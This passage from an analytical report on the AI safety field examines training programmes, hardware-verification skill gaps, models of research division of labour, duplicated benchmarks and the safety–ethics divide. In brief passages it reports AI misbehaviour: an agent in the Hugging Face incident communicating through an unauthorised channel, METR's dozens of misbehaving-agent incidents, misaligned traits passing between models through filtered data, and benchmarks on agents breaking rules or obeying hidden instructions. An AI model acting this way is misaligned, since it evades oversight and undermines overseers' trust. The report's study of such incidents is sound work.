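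ARENA shows the effect at an earlier stage. Applications rose from about 370 for its January 2026 course to 571 for the summer course, while the number of people who finished fell from 29 to 26. SPAR, by contrast, expanded from just over 200 expected places in its autumn 2025 round to more than 500 a year later, partly because it accepts less experienced mentors. It requires them to have at least as much research experience as a late-stage PhD student or a MATS fellow.

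The number of graduates may soon put more pressure on employers. MATS is moving to three cohorts a year. If each had 120 fellows, it would train 360 people a year, compared with about 450 in its first four years. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, planned to grow from 15 researchers to at least 30 in a year, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Employing 360 graduates would take 24 expansions of that size every year. Fewer than 360 would need new jobs, because some fellows already have jobs or will take extensions, but there would still be too many for a few growing organisations to hire.

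In April 2026 Kairos argued that the biggest shortage was now of generalists who can run projects, organise events and start organisations. Kairos runs a residency for such people, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but MATS has also added a track for founders and field-builders. The two accounts are compatible, because good founders and project managers can create places for researchers if they also find people able to judge the research.

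Automation could move the bottleneck again. MATS's interviewees expected to need fewer junior people for routine technical work within two to five years, and more people with the judgement to choose research questions. Experienced engineers were also better at noticing when an AI tool had written bad code. Programmes can teach a technique in a few weeks, but such judgement usually takes years of supervised work, so organisations that stop hiring junior staff will eventually have fewer senior staff.

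### The missing hardware skills

The engineering in ARENA's curriculum is almost entirely about building, training and testing models in Python. The curriculum covers none of the skills that the Berkeley workshop found missing, such as optics and hardware security. It also omits field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), which demonstration devices may need and whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture.

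MATS has a similar bias in at least one of its main tracks. An analysis of MATS admissions for summer 2026 gives the formula for ranking applicants to the empirical track:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Machine-learning engineering makes up half of the technical execution score, software engineering 30% and mathematics 20%. Assessors multiply the research score by 0.6 if an applicant's experience is far from the research on offer.

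Under the formula, an experienced chip designer with 9 out of 10 for research, 3 for machine learning, 7 for software, 8 for mathematics and 7 for soft skills would score 5.6. A recent machine-learning graduate with 8 for machine learning and 7 for everything else would score 7.2. Ranking the graduate higher makes sense for projects on language models, but the formula would be a poor way to find someone to build a tamper-resistant enclosure.

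Other tracks may be more suitable. The same analysis lists Technical Governance and Compute Infrastructure among the summer tracks, but doesn't describe their projects. MATS's *Summer 2026* page now includes Systems Security and Policy & Governance, but neither of the earlier names. MATS can support hardware work, since Cankaya did some of his verification research under its name. Its autumn call for applications welcomed technical researchers with no machine-learning experience, and policy professionals with backgrounds in nuclear policy or US–China relations. Such people could help design a verification agreement, but couldn't build the equipment.

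Recruitment narrows the pool of candidates further. ARENA advertises mainly through the 80,000 Hours job board, AI safety channels and its own mailing list, and it selects partly for skill in Python. Its occupation lists for the two 2026 courses include two cybersecurity practitioners and no hardware engineers, although ten people were listed as "other". None of the programmes described here has announced a recruitment drive in the chip industry. Few recruiters seem to have approached chip engineers, so the shortage doesn't show that they are uninterested in AI safety.

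Employers of hardware specialists may also have little influence on what the programmes teach. MATS's interviewees named gaps in research judgement, experience with large codebases and experience of government, but none in hardware. Most of the interviews concerned technical AI safety, and the sample could easily have missed a hardware group with only a few staff. A programme that responds to demand from the largest employers will keep training people for those employers.

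Adding a week on FPGAs to ARENA would do little to help, because hardware security takes years to learn. An engineer who already knows it could learn the basics of AI data centres and verification agreements much faster. Kairos thinks short in-person workshops are the most effective way to persuade people who already know about AI safety to move into it full time. It plans new workshops for mid-career people and specialist audiences, and one for chip and network engineers would fit that plan.

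These engineers would still need a project, equipment and a supervisor. A MATS fellow's $12,000 computing budget suits model research better than work that needs optical test equipment. Time is less of an obstacle, because a fellowship and its extension could be long enough for a small team to build a demonstration gateway. Supervisors are hard to find, because the few people qualified to teach are also building the prototypes.

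### Combining training with research

Training programmes also produce much of the field's research. MATS leads the conference-paper ranking described earlier, from *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, though the ranking credits training programmes generously.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of the technical and safety features of AI agents on the market, shows what that credit can mean. MATS paid stipends to two authors and provided a research manager. One of the two led the project and developed its method, while two other authors supervised it. MATS clearly contributed, but so did the supervisors and their employers. In a discussion of *What holds AI safety together?*, an analysis of co-authorship, its compilers recognised the same difficulty in dividing credit, since fellowships borrow mentors from universities and companies.

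FAR.AI funds research, governance work and field-building from one budget. In 2025 it secured at least $30 million for research, workshops, fellowships for at least 20 people a year, and a new technical governance team, which will work on ways to verify developers' safety claims. Counting all the money as either research or field-building would be misleading.

Working on a real research problem teaches trainees to cope with unclear results, and they may discover something useful. One project at Anthropic's fellowship programme produced a significant safety finding. Fellows had a model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a second model on those numbers, and it acquired the same preference. Misaligned behaviour could spread in the same way, even after the fellows filtered the data, but only between models that started from the same base.

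Working together also helps employers decide whom to hire. MATS's interviewees trusted having worked with someone, or a recommendation from a colleague they knew, more than interviews or publications. SPAR says its mentors often invite people back or hire them. Even a three-month project can be too short to show whether someone can work without close supervision, so some employers wanted longer trials. Others preferred four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but produce less research.

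The main drawback is that trainees tend to work on their mentors' topics. In one MATS cybersecurity group the mentors assign the project's direction, while several other groups let fellows choose from a list or suggest their own ideas. Neel Nanda, an interpretability mentor, has worked with about 60 fellows, so his view of which problems matter has influenced many new researchers. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports that its staff led three SPAR projects with 15 trainees in its own area of research.

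Learning an established method from an expert is often the best way to start, and people can change topics later. But when a topic has hardly any mentors, few people learn it and few go on to mentor others. *A genealogy of AI safety*, which traces the history of the field's research directions, finds that technical safety work has become concentrated around a handful of organisations, with Anthropic the most connected. Hardware verification will remain outside that concentration unless someone pays experienced engineers to teach it.

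### Do programmes steer people towards frontier developers?

Critics worry that the programmes supply the companies whose products create much of the risk, and some programmes have close links to those companies. MATS has a large group of mentors who share applicants and projects, and Anthropic runs the session where they present their ideas. Researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Redwood Research are among those who propose projects, and MATS says people from the group often end up at these three organisations. Anthropic's own six-month fellowship pays $2,100 a week, and Longterm Wiki reports that Anthropic has hired more than 40% of its fellows.

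The skills these programmes teach are also useful for making models more capable. ARENA acknowledges this and tries to select people who are likely to pursue safety rather than general AI development. In the 2024 survey, MATS found three alumni who described their work as AI capabilities. Two worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its abilities, though one combined this with alignment. The third worked with start-ups. The three were about 4% of the 72 respondents, but more than half of the alumni didn't reply.

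Defenders of the programmes answer that someone has to make the most capable models safer, and much of that work requires access that only their developers have. According to MATS's interviewees, people can't learn to turn a research idea into a production safeguard outside these companies. Engineers have to reduce harmful behaviour without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. Putting people with safety training in those jobs could affect products that millions of people use.

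That is a good argument for having safety staff inside the companies, but a weaker one for sending new fellows there. The same interviewees said companies mostly fill these production jobs with experienced engineers they already employ. Fellows are more likely to get research roles. Some of those roles also need access to frontier models, but others involve work that a university or non-profit could do on open-weight models, so the case for joining a company depends on the job.

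The training programmes also supply critics and evaluators. MATS has mentors from METR, the UK institute, GovAI and RAND, and says about 10% of its alumni who finished before 2025 have co-founded AI safety start-ups. Its alumni helped to found Apollo Research, which now has evaluators inside OpenAI.

The headline placement figures can't settle the dispute because they combine company safety teams with independent groups. MATS and Kairos could help settle it by publishing how many people go to each employer and how many do safety, capability or general engineering work there. A follow-up after two years would show whether people who join companies stay in safety roles.

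## How to tell whether another organisation adds anything

Marginal contribution is the difference one more person, grant or organisation makes, given what everyone else is doing. Knowing where trainees end up would not show how much their new jobs add in this sense. An organisation can produce a lot and still add little if others would have done the same work. It can also add more than its own output if it removes an obstacle for everyone else. A few simple models help tell these cases apart.

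### Several teams on one problem

Suppose *n* teams are trying to solve a problem, each has a chance *p* of solving it, and one success is enough. If the teams succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If three teams each have an independent 20% chance of succeeding, there is a 49% chance that at least one will. An extra team only matters if all the others fail, so each one adds less than the one before. The first adds 20 percentage points, the third 12.8 and the tenth 2.7.

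If all three teams rely on the same idea, they succeed or fail together, and their joint chance of success is 20%, the same as for one team. Most real cases lie in between. If there is a 50% chance that the teams succeed or fail together, their joint chance is 34%, and the third team adds 6.4 percentage points. A weaker team with a different idea can therefore add more than a copy of the best team. If one team has a 20% chance, a perfect copy adds nothing, while an unrelated team with a 10% chance adds 8 points.

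The formula also assumes that people can recognise a success. That is reasonable for a network tap, which either delivers a readable signal or doesn't, but less so for a training method that might have made a model honest or merely better at hiding its dishonesty.

When success is hard to recognise, a second team can help by checking the first team's result. Suppose half of all proposed methods work, and a study gives a favourable result for 80% of those that work and 20% of those that don't. One favourable study raises the probability that a method works from 50% to 80%, and a second, independent one raises it to 94%. But if the second study repeats the first one's flawed test, the probability stays at 80%.

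### Dividing teams between two approaches

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Kitcher considers what a scientific community should do when everyone agrees that one method is better than another. He imagines chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. Each has a better chance with X-ray crystallography than with guesswork and toy models, so they all choose crystallography. They never find the structure, because only the models would have worked. Each chemist chose sensibly, but the community would have done better if some had used the less promising method.

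The reason is that returns diminish as more people use the same method. In one version of Kitcher's model, a method with *n* workers succeeds with probability *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)). Here *p* is the chance of success with unlimited effort, and *k* measures how quickly extra workers raise the chance towards that ceiling. If there are *N* workers and both methods respond at the same rate, the best number to put on the better method is

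*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*

Some workers should therefore use the worse method whenever ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂ is less than *kN*. This condition is more likely to hold when the workforce is large, the methods respond quickly to effort, or the methods are nearly equally promising.

As an example, suppose ten teams can work on approach A, which succeeds with probability 0.6(1 − 0.7^*n*), or approach B, which succeeds with probability 0.3(1 − 0.7^*n*). Each extra team closes 30% of the remaining gap to the approach's ceiling. With equal numbers of teams, approach A is always twice as likely to succeed. If the two approaches succeed or fail independently, the chances are:

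| Teams on A and B | A succeeds | B succeeds | At least one succeeds | Both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 0.583 | 0 | 0.583 | 0 |
| 8 and 2 | 0.565 | 0.153 | 0.632 | 0.087 |
| 7 and 3 | 0.551 | 0.197 | 0.639 | 0.109 |
| 6 and 4 | 0.529 | 0.228 | 0.637 | 0.121 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.499 | 0.250 | 0.624 | 0.125 |

If only one approach needs to succeed, the best split is seven teams on approach A and three on approach B. Moving three teams from A to B lowers A's chance of success by only about 3 percentage points and gives B a chance of almost 20%. Kitcher's formula gives about six teams for A instead of seven because he assumes, to simplify the algebra, that the two approaches can't both succeed.

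### When the goal requires both

The two approaches in the "at least one" column are substitutes. But many jobs in AI safety are complements, as in the training cap described earlier, which would need both model tests and hardware evidence. In the last column, which applies to such cases, the best split is five and five, with a 12.5% chance of success, compared with 10.9% for seven and three. Putting all ten teams on the more promising approach guarantees failure.

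The ceilings of 0.6 and 0.3 no longer affect the best split, because they multiply the result by the same amount however the teams are divided. The best split now depends on how quickly each approach responds to effort. If each team on approach B closed only 10% of the remaining gap, the best split would be four on A and six on B. So if a plan needs hardware verification, pessimism about the hardware may be a reason to choose another plan, but not to assign fewer people to the hardware.

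The value of one more organisation also depends heavily on what the others are working on. Suppose nine teams work on approach A, one works on approach B, and an eleventh becomes available. If only one approach needs to succeed, the new team raises the chance of reaching the goal by 0.7 percentage points on A and 2.7 on B. If both need to succeed, it adds less than 0.1 points on A and 3.6 on B, more than 50 times as much. Someone who thinks the two cases are equally likely should split the original ten teams six and four.

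These figures all assume that the first team on an approach adds the most, but Kitcher also considers methods that need a critical mass of workers. Suppose an approach reaches its full potential with six teams, and *n* teams achieve the fraction 3(*n*/6)² − 2(*n*/6)³ of it. The first team achieves only 7% of the potential, while the third adds 24 percentage points. A single researcher has little reason to switch to a neglected method of this kind, and Kitcher suggests that laboratory directors can solve this problem by bringing their staff with them. If hardware verification works like this, one new organisation might achieve little even if four together could change the field substantially.

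### How credit steers researchers

Nobody assigns researchers to approaches, so how they divide among them depends partly on what rewards them. Kitcher shows that ambition can help spread researchers across methods. He assumes that if a method succeeds, everyone using it is equally likely to win a prize. A researcher's chance of winning is then the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it, so some people leave a crowded method for a less promising one.

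Suppose each approach in the ten-team example has its own prize. With all ten teams on approach A, each has a 5.8% chance of winning, and a team that switches to approach B raises its chance to 9%. A second team also gains by switching, but a third would lower its chance. Eight teams therefore end up on A and two on B, which gives a 63.2% chance of at least one success, close to the best possible 63.9%. If the goal requires both approaches to succeed, the same prizes lead to the same split, but the chance of success is only 8.7%, compared with 12.5% for an even split.

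In science, most of the credit for a discovery goes to whoever makes it first. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens, 2003) explains this rule as a way of dividing resources between research programmes to benefit society most. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) points out that such models suit races with a definite end, like the one to find the structure of DNA, where making the same discovery again adds little.

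AI safety has few such finishing lines, and a second team is often useful as a check. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that the priority rule discourages replication because the second team gets little or no credit, and that the case for the rule relies on strong assumptions about how well findings replicate. *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* (Rubin and Schneider, 2020) questions whether the rule is fair, because credit also depends on how news of a discovery spreads. A hardware group that publishes a research note may get less credit than a famous AI company with the same result.

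### Simulations of explorers and followers

In Kitcher's model, researchers know each method's chance of success. Weisberg and Muldoon drop that assumption and simulate researchers who discover the value of an approach only by trying it. Each approach is a square on a grid of 10,201. Most squares are worthless, but two hills contain useful results, with the best at their peaks. Some researchers work alone, "followers" prefer squares that others have already visited, and "mavericks" avoid them.

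The mavericks seemed to do far better. Ten of them found both peaks in 99% of runs, taking 80 steps on average. Ten followers never found both, and ten independent researchers did so in 95% of runs but typically took thousands of steps. Mavericks also seemed to help others. Adding ten of them to a group of 400 followers raised the share of useful squares explored from 17% to 28%. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that mavericks stimulate followers, and that a mixture is probably best if mavericks cost more to support.

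But the program contained mistakes. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) found in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* that the independent researchers stood still 98% of the time when they were in the worthless areas. Many followers moved back and forth between two squares because the code used "greater than or equal to" where the published rule required "greater than". In the corrected simulation, ten independent researchers found both peaks every time, while ten mavericks did so in only 75% of runs. When 50 mavericks joined 100 followers, the followers' own share of the useful squares fell from 23% to 21%, so the whole benefit came from what the mavericks found themselves.

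Other researchers have also found the model fragile. *Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded* (2018) reproduced the original results in another programming language but found that small changes to the simulated researchers' rules affected the results. In *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, Thoma (2015) attributes the result that everyone should be a maverick to implausible modelling choices. In her alternative model, a mixture of explorers and followers can be beneficial.

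The results depend as much on the shape of the landscape as on the rules. Alexander and colleagues tested two landscapes, one where similar approaches had similar value and one where a small change could have any effect. Copying successful colleagues sped up progress on the first, in one case cutting the average search from about 995 steps to 253, but didn't help on the second. They doubt that anyone can know which kind of landscape a real research topic has. The simulations therefore don't justify supporting an AI safety group just because it is unconventional.

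### Sharing results too early

Communication can also reduce variety, because a convincing mistake can persuade almost everyone at once. For much of the 20th century, doctors had two explanations for stomach ulcers, excess acid and bacteria. In 1954 a study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, and most researchers abandoned the bacterial theory. But the study had used a stain that doesn't show the relevant bacteria well. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall later showed that bacteria cause most ulcers, and won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

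The philosopher Kevin Zollman has modelled how a group of researchers can wrongly abandon the better of two options. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) describes his simulations. Researchers choose between a familiar treatment that works 50% of the time and a new one that works 50.1% of the time. In each round, they run 1,000 trials of the treatment they think is better, share the results with their contacts and update their beliefs. If the new treatment does badly by chance and everyone abandons it, nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake.

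When researchers all share results with each other, the group agrees sooner but is more likely to choose the worse treatment. If they form a ring and share only with their two neighbours, unlucky results spread more slowly, and a few people are more likely to keep testing the better treatment. Zollman found that starting with more stubborn beliefs has a similar effect. The variety only needs to be temporary, because the group eventually has to adopt the better treatment.

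Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model with other numbers and found that sharing less helps only when learning is very hard. In a group of six, the ring's advantage shrank to about 2 percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 53%. The advantage was larger with small groups and small samples. When learning is easier, sharing less only slows the group down. They conclude that research communities usually can't tell which situation they are in, and that there are better ways to avoid mistakes than restricting communication.

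Hardware verification has few researchers, but the other two conditions may not hold, and engineers who can't see each other's work would waste scarce time. The model more strongly supports continuing to fund an unpopular line of work until there is good evidence against it. Anthropic's automated researchers used nearly uniform methods against sycophancy, which shows why variety deserves attention. Sharing scores may not have caused that uniformity, because the agents also ran the same AI model.

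### Matching people to work

Some reasons to divide labour don't depend on simulations. Alexander and colleagues cite Adam Smith's pin factory, where specialisation made each worker at least 240 times as productive. They add that a scientific community without any division of labour would duplicate work, waste differences in talent and could not manage complex projects.

In economics, comparative advantage depends on what each person or organisation gives up by doing one job instead of another. Suppose a large research group can produce 12 model evaluations or six hardware designs a year, while a small firm can produce three of either. The large group can produce more of either, but it gives up two evaluations for each design, while the firm gives up only one, so the firm has the comparative advantage in hardware.

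If both split their time equally between evaluations and hardware, they produce 7.5 evaluations and 4.5 designs. If the firm does only hardware and the large group spends a quarter of its time on hardware, they produce nine evaluations and the same 4.5 designs. The extra 1.5 evaluations come entirely from dividing the work better.

By the same reasoning, the chip designer who scored below a machine-learning graduate under the MATS formula has a comparative advantage in hardware. But specialisation has limits. Kitcher points out that retraining is difficult, which can stop people from moving to the field that needs them. An organisation may also need to know something about neighbouring work, as when a lawyer drafts a rule about computing power.

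A new organisation's contribution also depends on where its staff come from. Suppose someone starts a new team on approach B when seven teams already work on approach A and three on approach B:

| Source of the new team's staff | Resulting teams on A and B | At least one succeeds | Both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An existing team on approach B | 7 and 3 | 0.639 | 0.109 |
| An existing team on approach A | 6 and 4 | 0.637 | 0.121 |
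| Outside the field | 7 and 4 | 0.653 | 0.126 |

In the first case, the organisation adds nothing unless its staff are more productive than they were before. In the second, it slightly reduces the chance of success if one approach is enough, but helps if the goal requires both. Recruiting from outside the field is the best option in both columns, which strengthens the case for approaching engineers in the chip industry. The table doesn't include what those engineers would have produced if they had stayed in that industry.

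### Would companies have done the work anyway?

A charity can also replace work that AI companies would otherwise have paid for, an argument that became more important after the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026. Companies have commercial reasons to invest in safety, since a serious incident can drive away customers and lead to regulation, so they fund safety work until more would no longer pay for itself. If a charity does some of that work, the company can spend less and end up with the same level of safety.

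Suppose a company would spend *D* on safety by itself, a charity contributes *C*, and the company cuts its own spending by a fraction *r* of that contribution. Total spending is then

*D* + (1 − *r*)*C*

If *D* is $100 million and *C* is $20 million, the charity adds nothing when *r* is 1 and $5 million when *r* is 0.75. *r* can be negative if the charity's work exposes problems that the company then has to fix. When *r* is −0.5, the charity adds $30 million.

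The second part of the argument is that safety work can reduce awareness of risk. Visible incidents make companies, governments and the public take AI risks more seriously. If safety work prevents those incidents, pressure for further safety measures weakens. Even work that companies would not have done themselves may therefore have little effect in the long run.

Neither part of the argument applies much to technical research on verification for international agreements, or to ambitious alignment research aimed at much more capable systems. Companies have little commercial reason to fund either, and neither does much to prevent visible incidents today. Supporters of the argument also favour policy advocacy, because it can help get a law passed after an incident.

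The argument is most convincing for work that improves a company's current products. A charity that pays for a better jailbreak filter may mainly save the company money. But the effect depends on how the company sets its budget. If a free method halves the cost of making a model safe, a company aiming for a fixed level of safety will halve its spending, while a company with a fixed budget can buy twice as much safety. The argument depends on companies behaving more like the first. A method that arrives a year before a company would have developed it could also prevent harm during that year.

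Independent evaluation is harder to replace, because a company can't supply an independent opinion of itself. Non-profits that cover their own costs in Anthropic's planned pilots do save the company money, as the argument implies, but their judgement would be less credible if Anthropic paid them. Their work may also lead the company to spend more on safety, if they find problems it had missed.

Companies' behaviour in 2026 partly fits the second part of the argument. After the break-in, Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators more access, which suggests that a visible incident increased their interest in safety. Some people go further and argue that preventing such incidents could be slightly harmful, because a larger warning might lead to a treaty. But incidents hurt people and businesses, and a treaty would require governments to respond well. The voluntary White House accord and the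 vague promise of joint guardrails are weak evidence that they would.

Even if its premises are right, this more radical conclusion holds only while AI systems are too weak to take control. After that point, a safety failure might be a catastrophe instead of a warning. Nobody knows when that point will come, so deliberately tolerating incidents would be dangerous.

Verification research is only partly an exception, because companies may fund some of the hardware work for their own reasons, such as detecting tampering by insiders or, for chip sellers, making exports easier. They have much less reason to pay for a gateway that the US and Chinese governments could both trust, so charitable money is more likely to add something there. Policy advocacy can prompt technology companies to lobby harder against it. Supporters of advocacy reply that this would at least cost the companies money, and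 that extra lobbying has diminishing returns.

### What nobody has measured

Applying these models to AI safety would require knowing how likely each approach is to succeed, how quickly another team would raise that chance, and how often the teams' mistakes coincide. No one has measured any of these. It is also unclear whether hardware verification needs a critical mass, and how much companies cut their spending when charities do the work. For training programmes, the closest thing to a measurement of marginal contribution is the survey-based estimate for AI Safety Camp.

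Kitcher admits that treating the probabilities as known is an idealisation, but replies that scientists often have a rough sense that too many or too few people are using a method, and that the numbers only make this sense precise. That is a fair defence of the general lesson, but rough numbers can't determine a budget. In the ten-team example, if either success is enough, approach B should get three teams with a ceiling of 0.3, one with a ceiling of 0.1, and none with a ceiling of 0.05. Experts could easily disagree by that much about a new technology. If both approaches must succeed, the best split is five and five for all three ceilings.

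The models therefore can't show how many of the field's roughly 1,100 people should work on hardware. That depends first on whether a plan for safe AI needs hardware verification, which is partly a political judgement about whether states will make agreements and trust each other to keep them.

Some of the missing numbers could be collected. Funders could record what rejected applicants did next and compare those who narrowly missed a grant with those who narrowly received one. Companies could publish their safety budgets from before and after outside groups took on part of the work. The chance that an approach will keep a superhuman system safe is much harder to estimate, because nobody has built such a system.

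## Where effort is duplicated and where nobody is working

Duplicated effort is work that repeats another team's and adds little to the chance of success or to confidence in the result. Organisations can study the same question, build the same tools and tests, or teach the same courses. They can also compete for the same staff and donors, which takes time away from their work. The evidence is strongest for tests and thinner for research and donors, and there is hardly any for courses and staff.

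### Research questions and tests

Catalyze Impact published descriptions of the eleven organisations in its winter 2024/25 incubation programme. Two of them, Wiser Human and Luthien, worked on AI control. Two others, Lyra Research and a company that had not yet announced its name, planned to use AI agents to automate safety research.

The control teams planned different products. Wiser Human would test which safeguards an AI could get around and show the results to companies' risk managers, while Luthien would turn Redwood Research's methods into software that companies could deploy. The automation teams' plans overlapped more, since both would start with evaluations and interpretability. The unnamed company intended to share some of its tools only with vetted researchers and organisations, both to prevent misuse and "to preserve our moat". Unless Lyra got access, it would have to build similar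 tools itself. These were only plans, and the two teams' work could still diverge.

Tests offer better evidence of duplication because their authors publish them. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, catalogued 40 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for the safety of AI agents, only two of them from 2023. Different teams had developed them largely independently, with overlapping coverage and incompatible scoring.

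The overlapping benchmarks do not seem to measure the same thing, so they are little use as checks on each other. Li and colleagues ran twelve models through four of them and compared the rankings using Kendall's W, a statistic that equals 1 when all the rankings agree. Four unrelated rankings would give 0.25 on average, and these four gave 0.10, so a good result on one benchmark was no reason to expect a good result on another.

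The four tests may all be right, because they covered three different kinds of risk: harmful requests from users, malicious instructions hidden in data, and agents that break rules to reach a goal. A model may handle one well and another badly. But a developer could make the same model look safe or unsafe by choosing which result to publish.

A crowded area can also have gaps. According to Li and colleagues, the 40 benchmarks barely test robustness and focus more on outside threats, such as attackers, than on problems that arise within the agent.

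*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 safety benchmarks, of which only seven had become widely used standards. The code repositories of 137 were stale. Benchmarks also used the same name for different measurements. For example, one "safety score" measured whether a model withheld forbidden information, while another measured the safety of its medical answers. Solanke concludes that the main problem is fragmentation rather than a shortage of tests. This is a preprint by a single author, and a stale repository may still hold a usable test, but the catalogue shows how hard it is to compare results.

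Even the reviews of benchmarks overlap. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in January, three months before Solanke's catalogue and four months before Li's. But Li and colleagues knew of the January review, which assessed the benchmarks' quality, and instead classified benchmarks' methods and tested whether their rankings agreed.

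### Courses, donors and staff

We know of no documented case of wasteful duplication between courses, though there may well be some. Two courses with similar content are wasteful only if they compete for students whom either could have taught. ARENA attracts far more applicants than it can take, so a similar course might easily find students. TARA used ARENA's materials instead of writing a new curriculum.

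Competition for donors is easier to document. At least eight of Catalyze's eleven organisations asked the same readers for specific sums, from as little as $50,000 for Anchor Research to $2 million for TamperSec. Together they sought about $4.3 million to $4.8 million. Nobody has shown that any of them lost funding to another, and a joint appeal may have saved donors some searching. But founders still had to prepare separate pitches, and donors had to compare eight very different projects.

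We have evidence of a shared staff shortage, as in hardware verification, but no example of one organisation losing a hire to another. When Coefficient Giving advertised in late 2025 for someone to recruit founders, it offered $5,000 for a successful referral. Atlas Computing replied with a related vacancy of its own.

### Why groups repeat each other's work

The simplest cause is that people don't know what others have done. Failed projects often go unpublished, so the next team may spend months discovering the same problem. Information can get lost even within one organisation. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams noticed in late May that an agent was communicating through an unauthorised channel, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the channel or its importance.

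Companies also keep information secret to protect their products or avoid helping attackers, so each company may have to discover the same failure for itself. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had documented dozens of incidents of misbehaving agents across the major AI companies. It wanted companies to log such incidents systematically and let outsiders investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations. Shared logs would let one company learn from another's mistakes without seeing its models.

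Founders may also copy organisations that have already raised money, because donors can assess a familiar kind of project more quickly. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, since similar start-ups may instead have responded separately to the same new research.

Similar non-profits have little reason to merge or close. Shareholders in a company can profit from selling it, as when Palo Alto Networks bought the AI security firm Protect AI for $634.5 million. Nobody owns shares in a non-profit, so its directors would mostly risk their own jobs by merging it with another. Donors who judge each application separately may never consider whether two of their grantees should combine.

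Researchers have similar incentives. They can publish a new benchmark but get little credit for maintaining an old one, which may help to explain Solanke's 137 stale repositories.

### The divide between AI safety and AI ethics

Researchers in AI ethics study problems such as biased decisions, unfair treatment and automated decisions that people cannot appeal. Some of their work is close to AI safety, because both fields try to explain how models reach their answers, teach models human values, and improve testing and regulation. Two studies suggest that the fields nevertheless have little contact with each other.

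*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) found that 83.1% of collaborations in AI safety and ethics research stayed within one of the two fields. Roytburg and Miller analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, using keywords to label each paper as safety, ethics or mixed. They then labelled researchers by their papers and mapped who had written with whom.

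Roytburg and Miller also describe the links between the fields as fragile, because 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors run through the best-connected 1% of authors. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the labels at random, so most of the concentration comes from the shape of the network, in which a few prolific authors connect almost everyone. Only about five percentage points come from the divide itself.

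The divide is also less sharp among regular contributors. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had published work that matched keywords from both fields. People can use a result without writing a paper with its author, so co-authorship measures social separation rather than the flow of ideas, as Roytburg and Miller acknowledge.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, come closer to measuring that flow. They collected 1,775 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers, and used a language model to score nearly all of them on how far each engaged with the other field's positions and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never referred to the other field.

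Of all the papers on AI safety or AI ethics, 95.4% counted as disengaged from the other field, many because they mentioned it only in passing. Only 59 papers substantially combined the two fields, often by applying a safety method to an ethical question, such as training a model on human preferences while asking whose preferences it should learn. Another 32 attacked the other field's approach, and 72 placed the two sets of concerns side by side without much engagement.

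The scores are somewhat subjective. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh rated a sample themselves, their agreement with the model was modest at first. It became substantial only after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own ratings. The finding that most papers never mention the other field depends less on fine judgements.

Neither study proves duplication. A paper about resisting jailbreaks doesn't need to cite one about facial recognition. Ethics and safety researchers both use autoencoders, networks that compress data into simpler patterns, but ethics researchers have used them to study bias, while safety researchers have used them to find the concepts inside a model.

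The studies show that groups can work on related problems for years with few ways to learn of each other's results. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that this can lead one field to rediscover the other's ideas. To measure how often that happens, someone would have to find pairs of papers that reached the same result without citing each other.

### The new organisations of 2024

The history of research directions mentioned earlier draws on a dataset, compiled in 2026, of 323 events between 2005 and June 2026. The events include foundings, grants and publications, and are linked to 129 actors and 18 research directions. The dataset lists 24 organisations founded in 2024 but only seven in 2025. Many of the 2024 organisations had one to five people, and interpretability and AI security were popular specialities.

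Start-ups in the same speciality can do different work, so having several of them is not necessarily duplication. The dataset lists both Goodfire and Transluce under interpretability, for example, but they do quite different jobs in OpenAI's embedded assessments. Even if two teams tackle the same problem, the second can add a lot if it is likely to fail for different reasons, as the formula for repeated attempts shows.

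The drop from 24 foundings to seven may not be real either. The compiler warns that the number of events reflects how the data were collected, and that recent years were searched in much more detail than early ones. Many of the foundings came from an earlier analysis of the field's growth, apparently the 2025 headcount, which could not have included organisations founded later. The dataset's totals also imply that nobody founded an organisation in the first half of 2026, which is hard to believe because the alignment group Sequent was newly announced that June.

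The dataset also shows that grants and papers on a topic often grow at different times. Governance grants grew from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, ahead of the growth in papers. Evaluations had no itemised grants before 2024 but about $97 million by the end of 2025. In interpretability, research came before funding. The topic had only about $1 million in itemised grants, and about 37 times as many papers per grant dollar as the field average.

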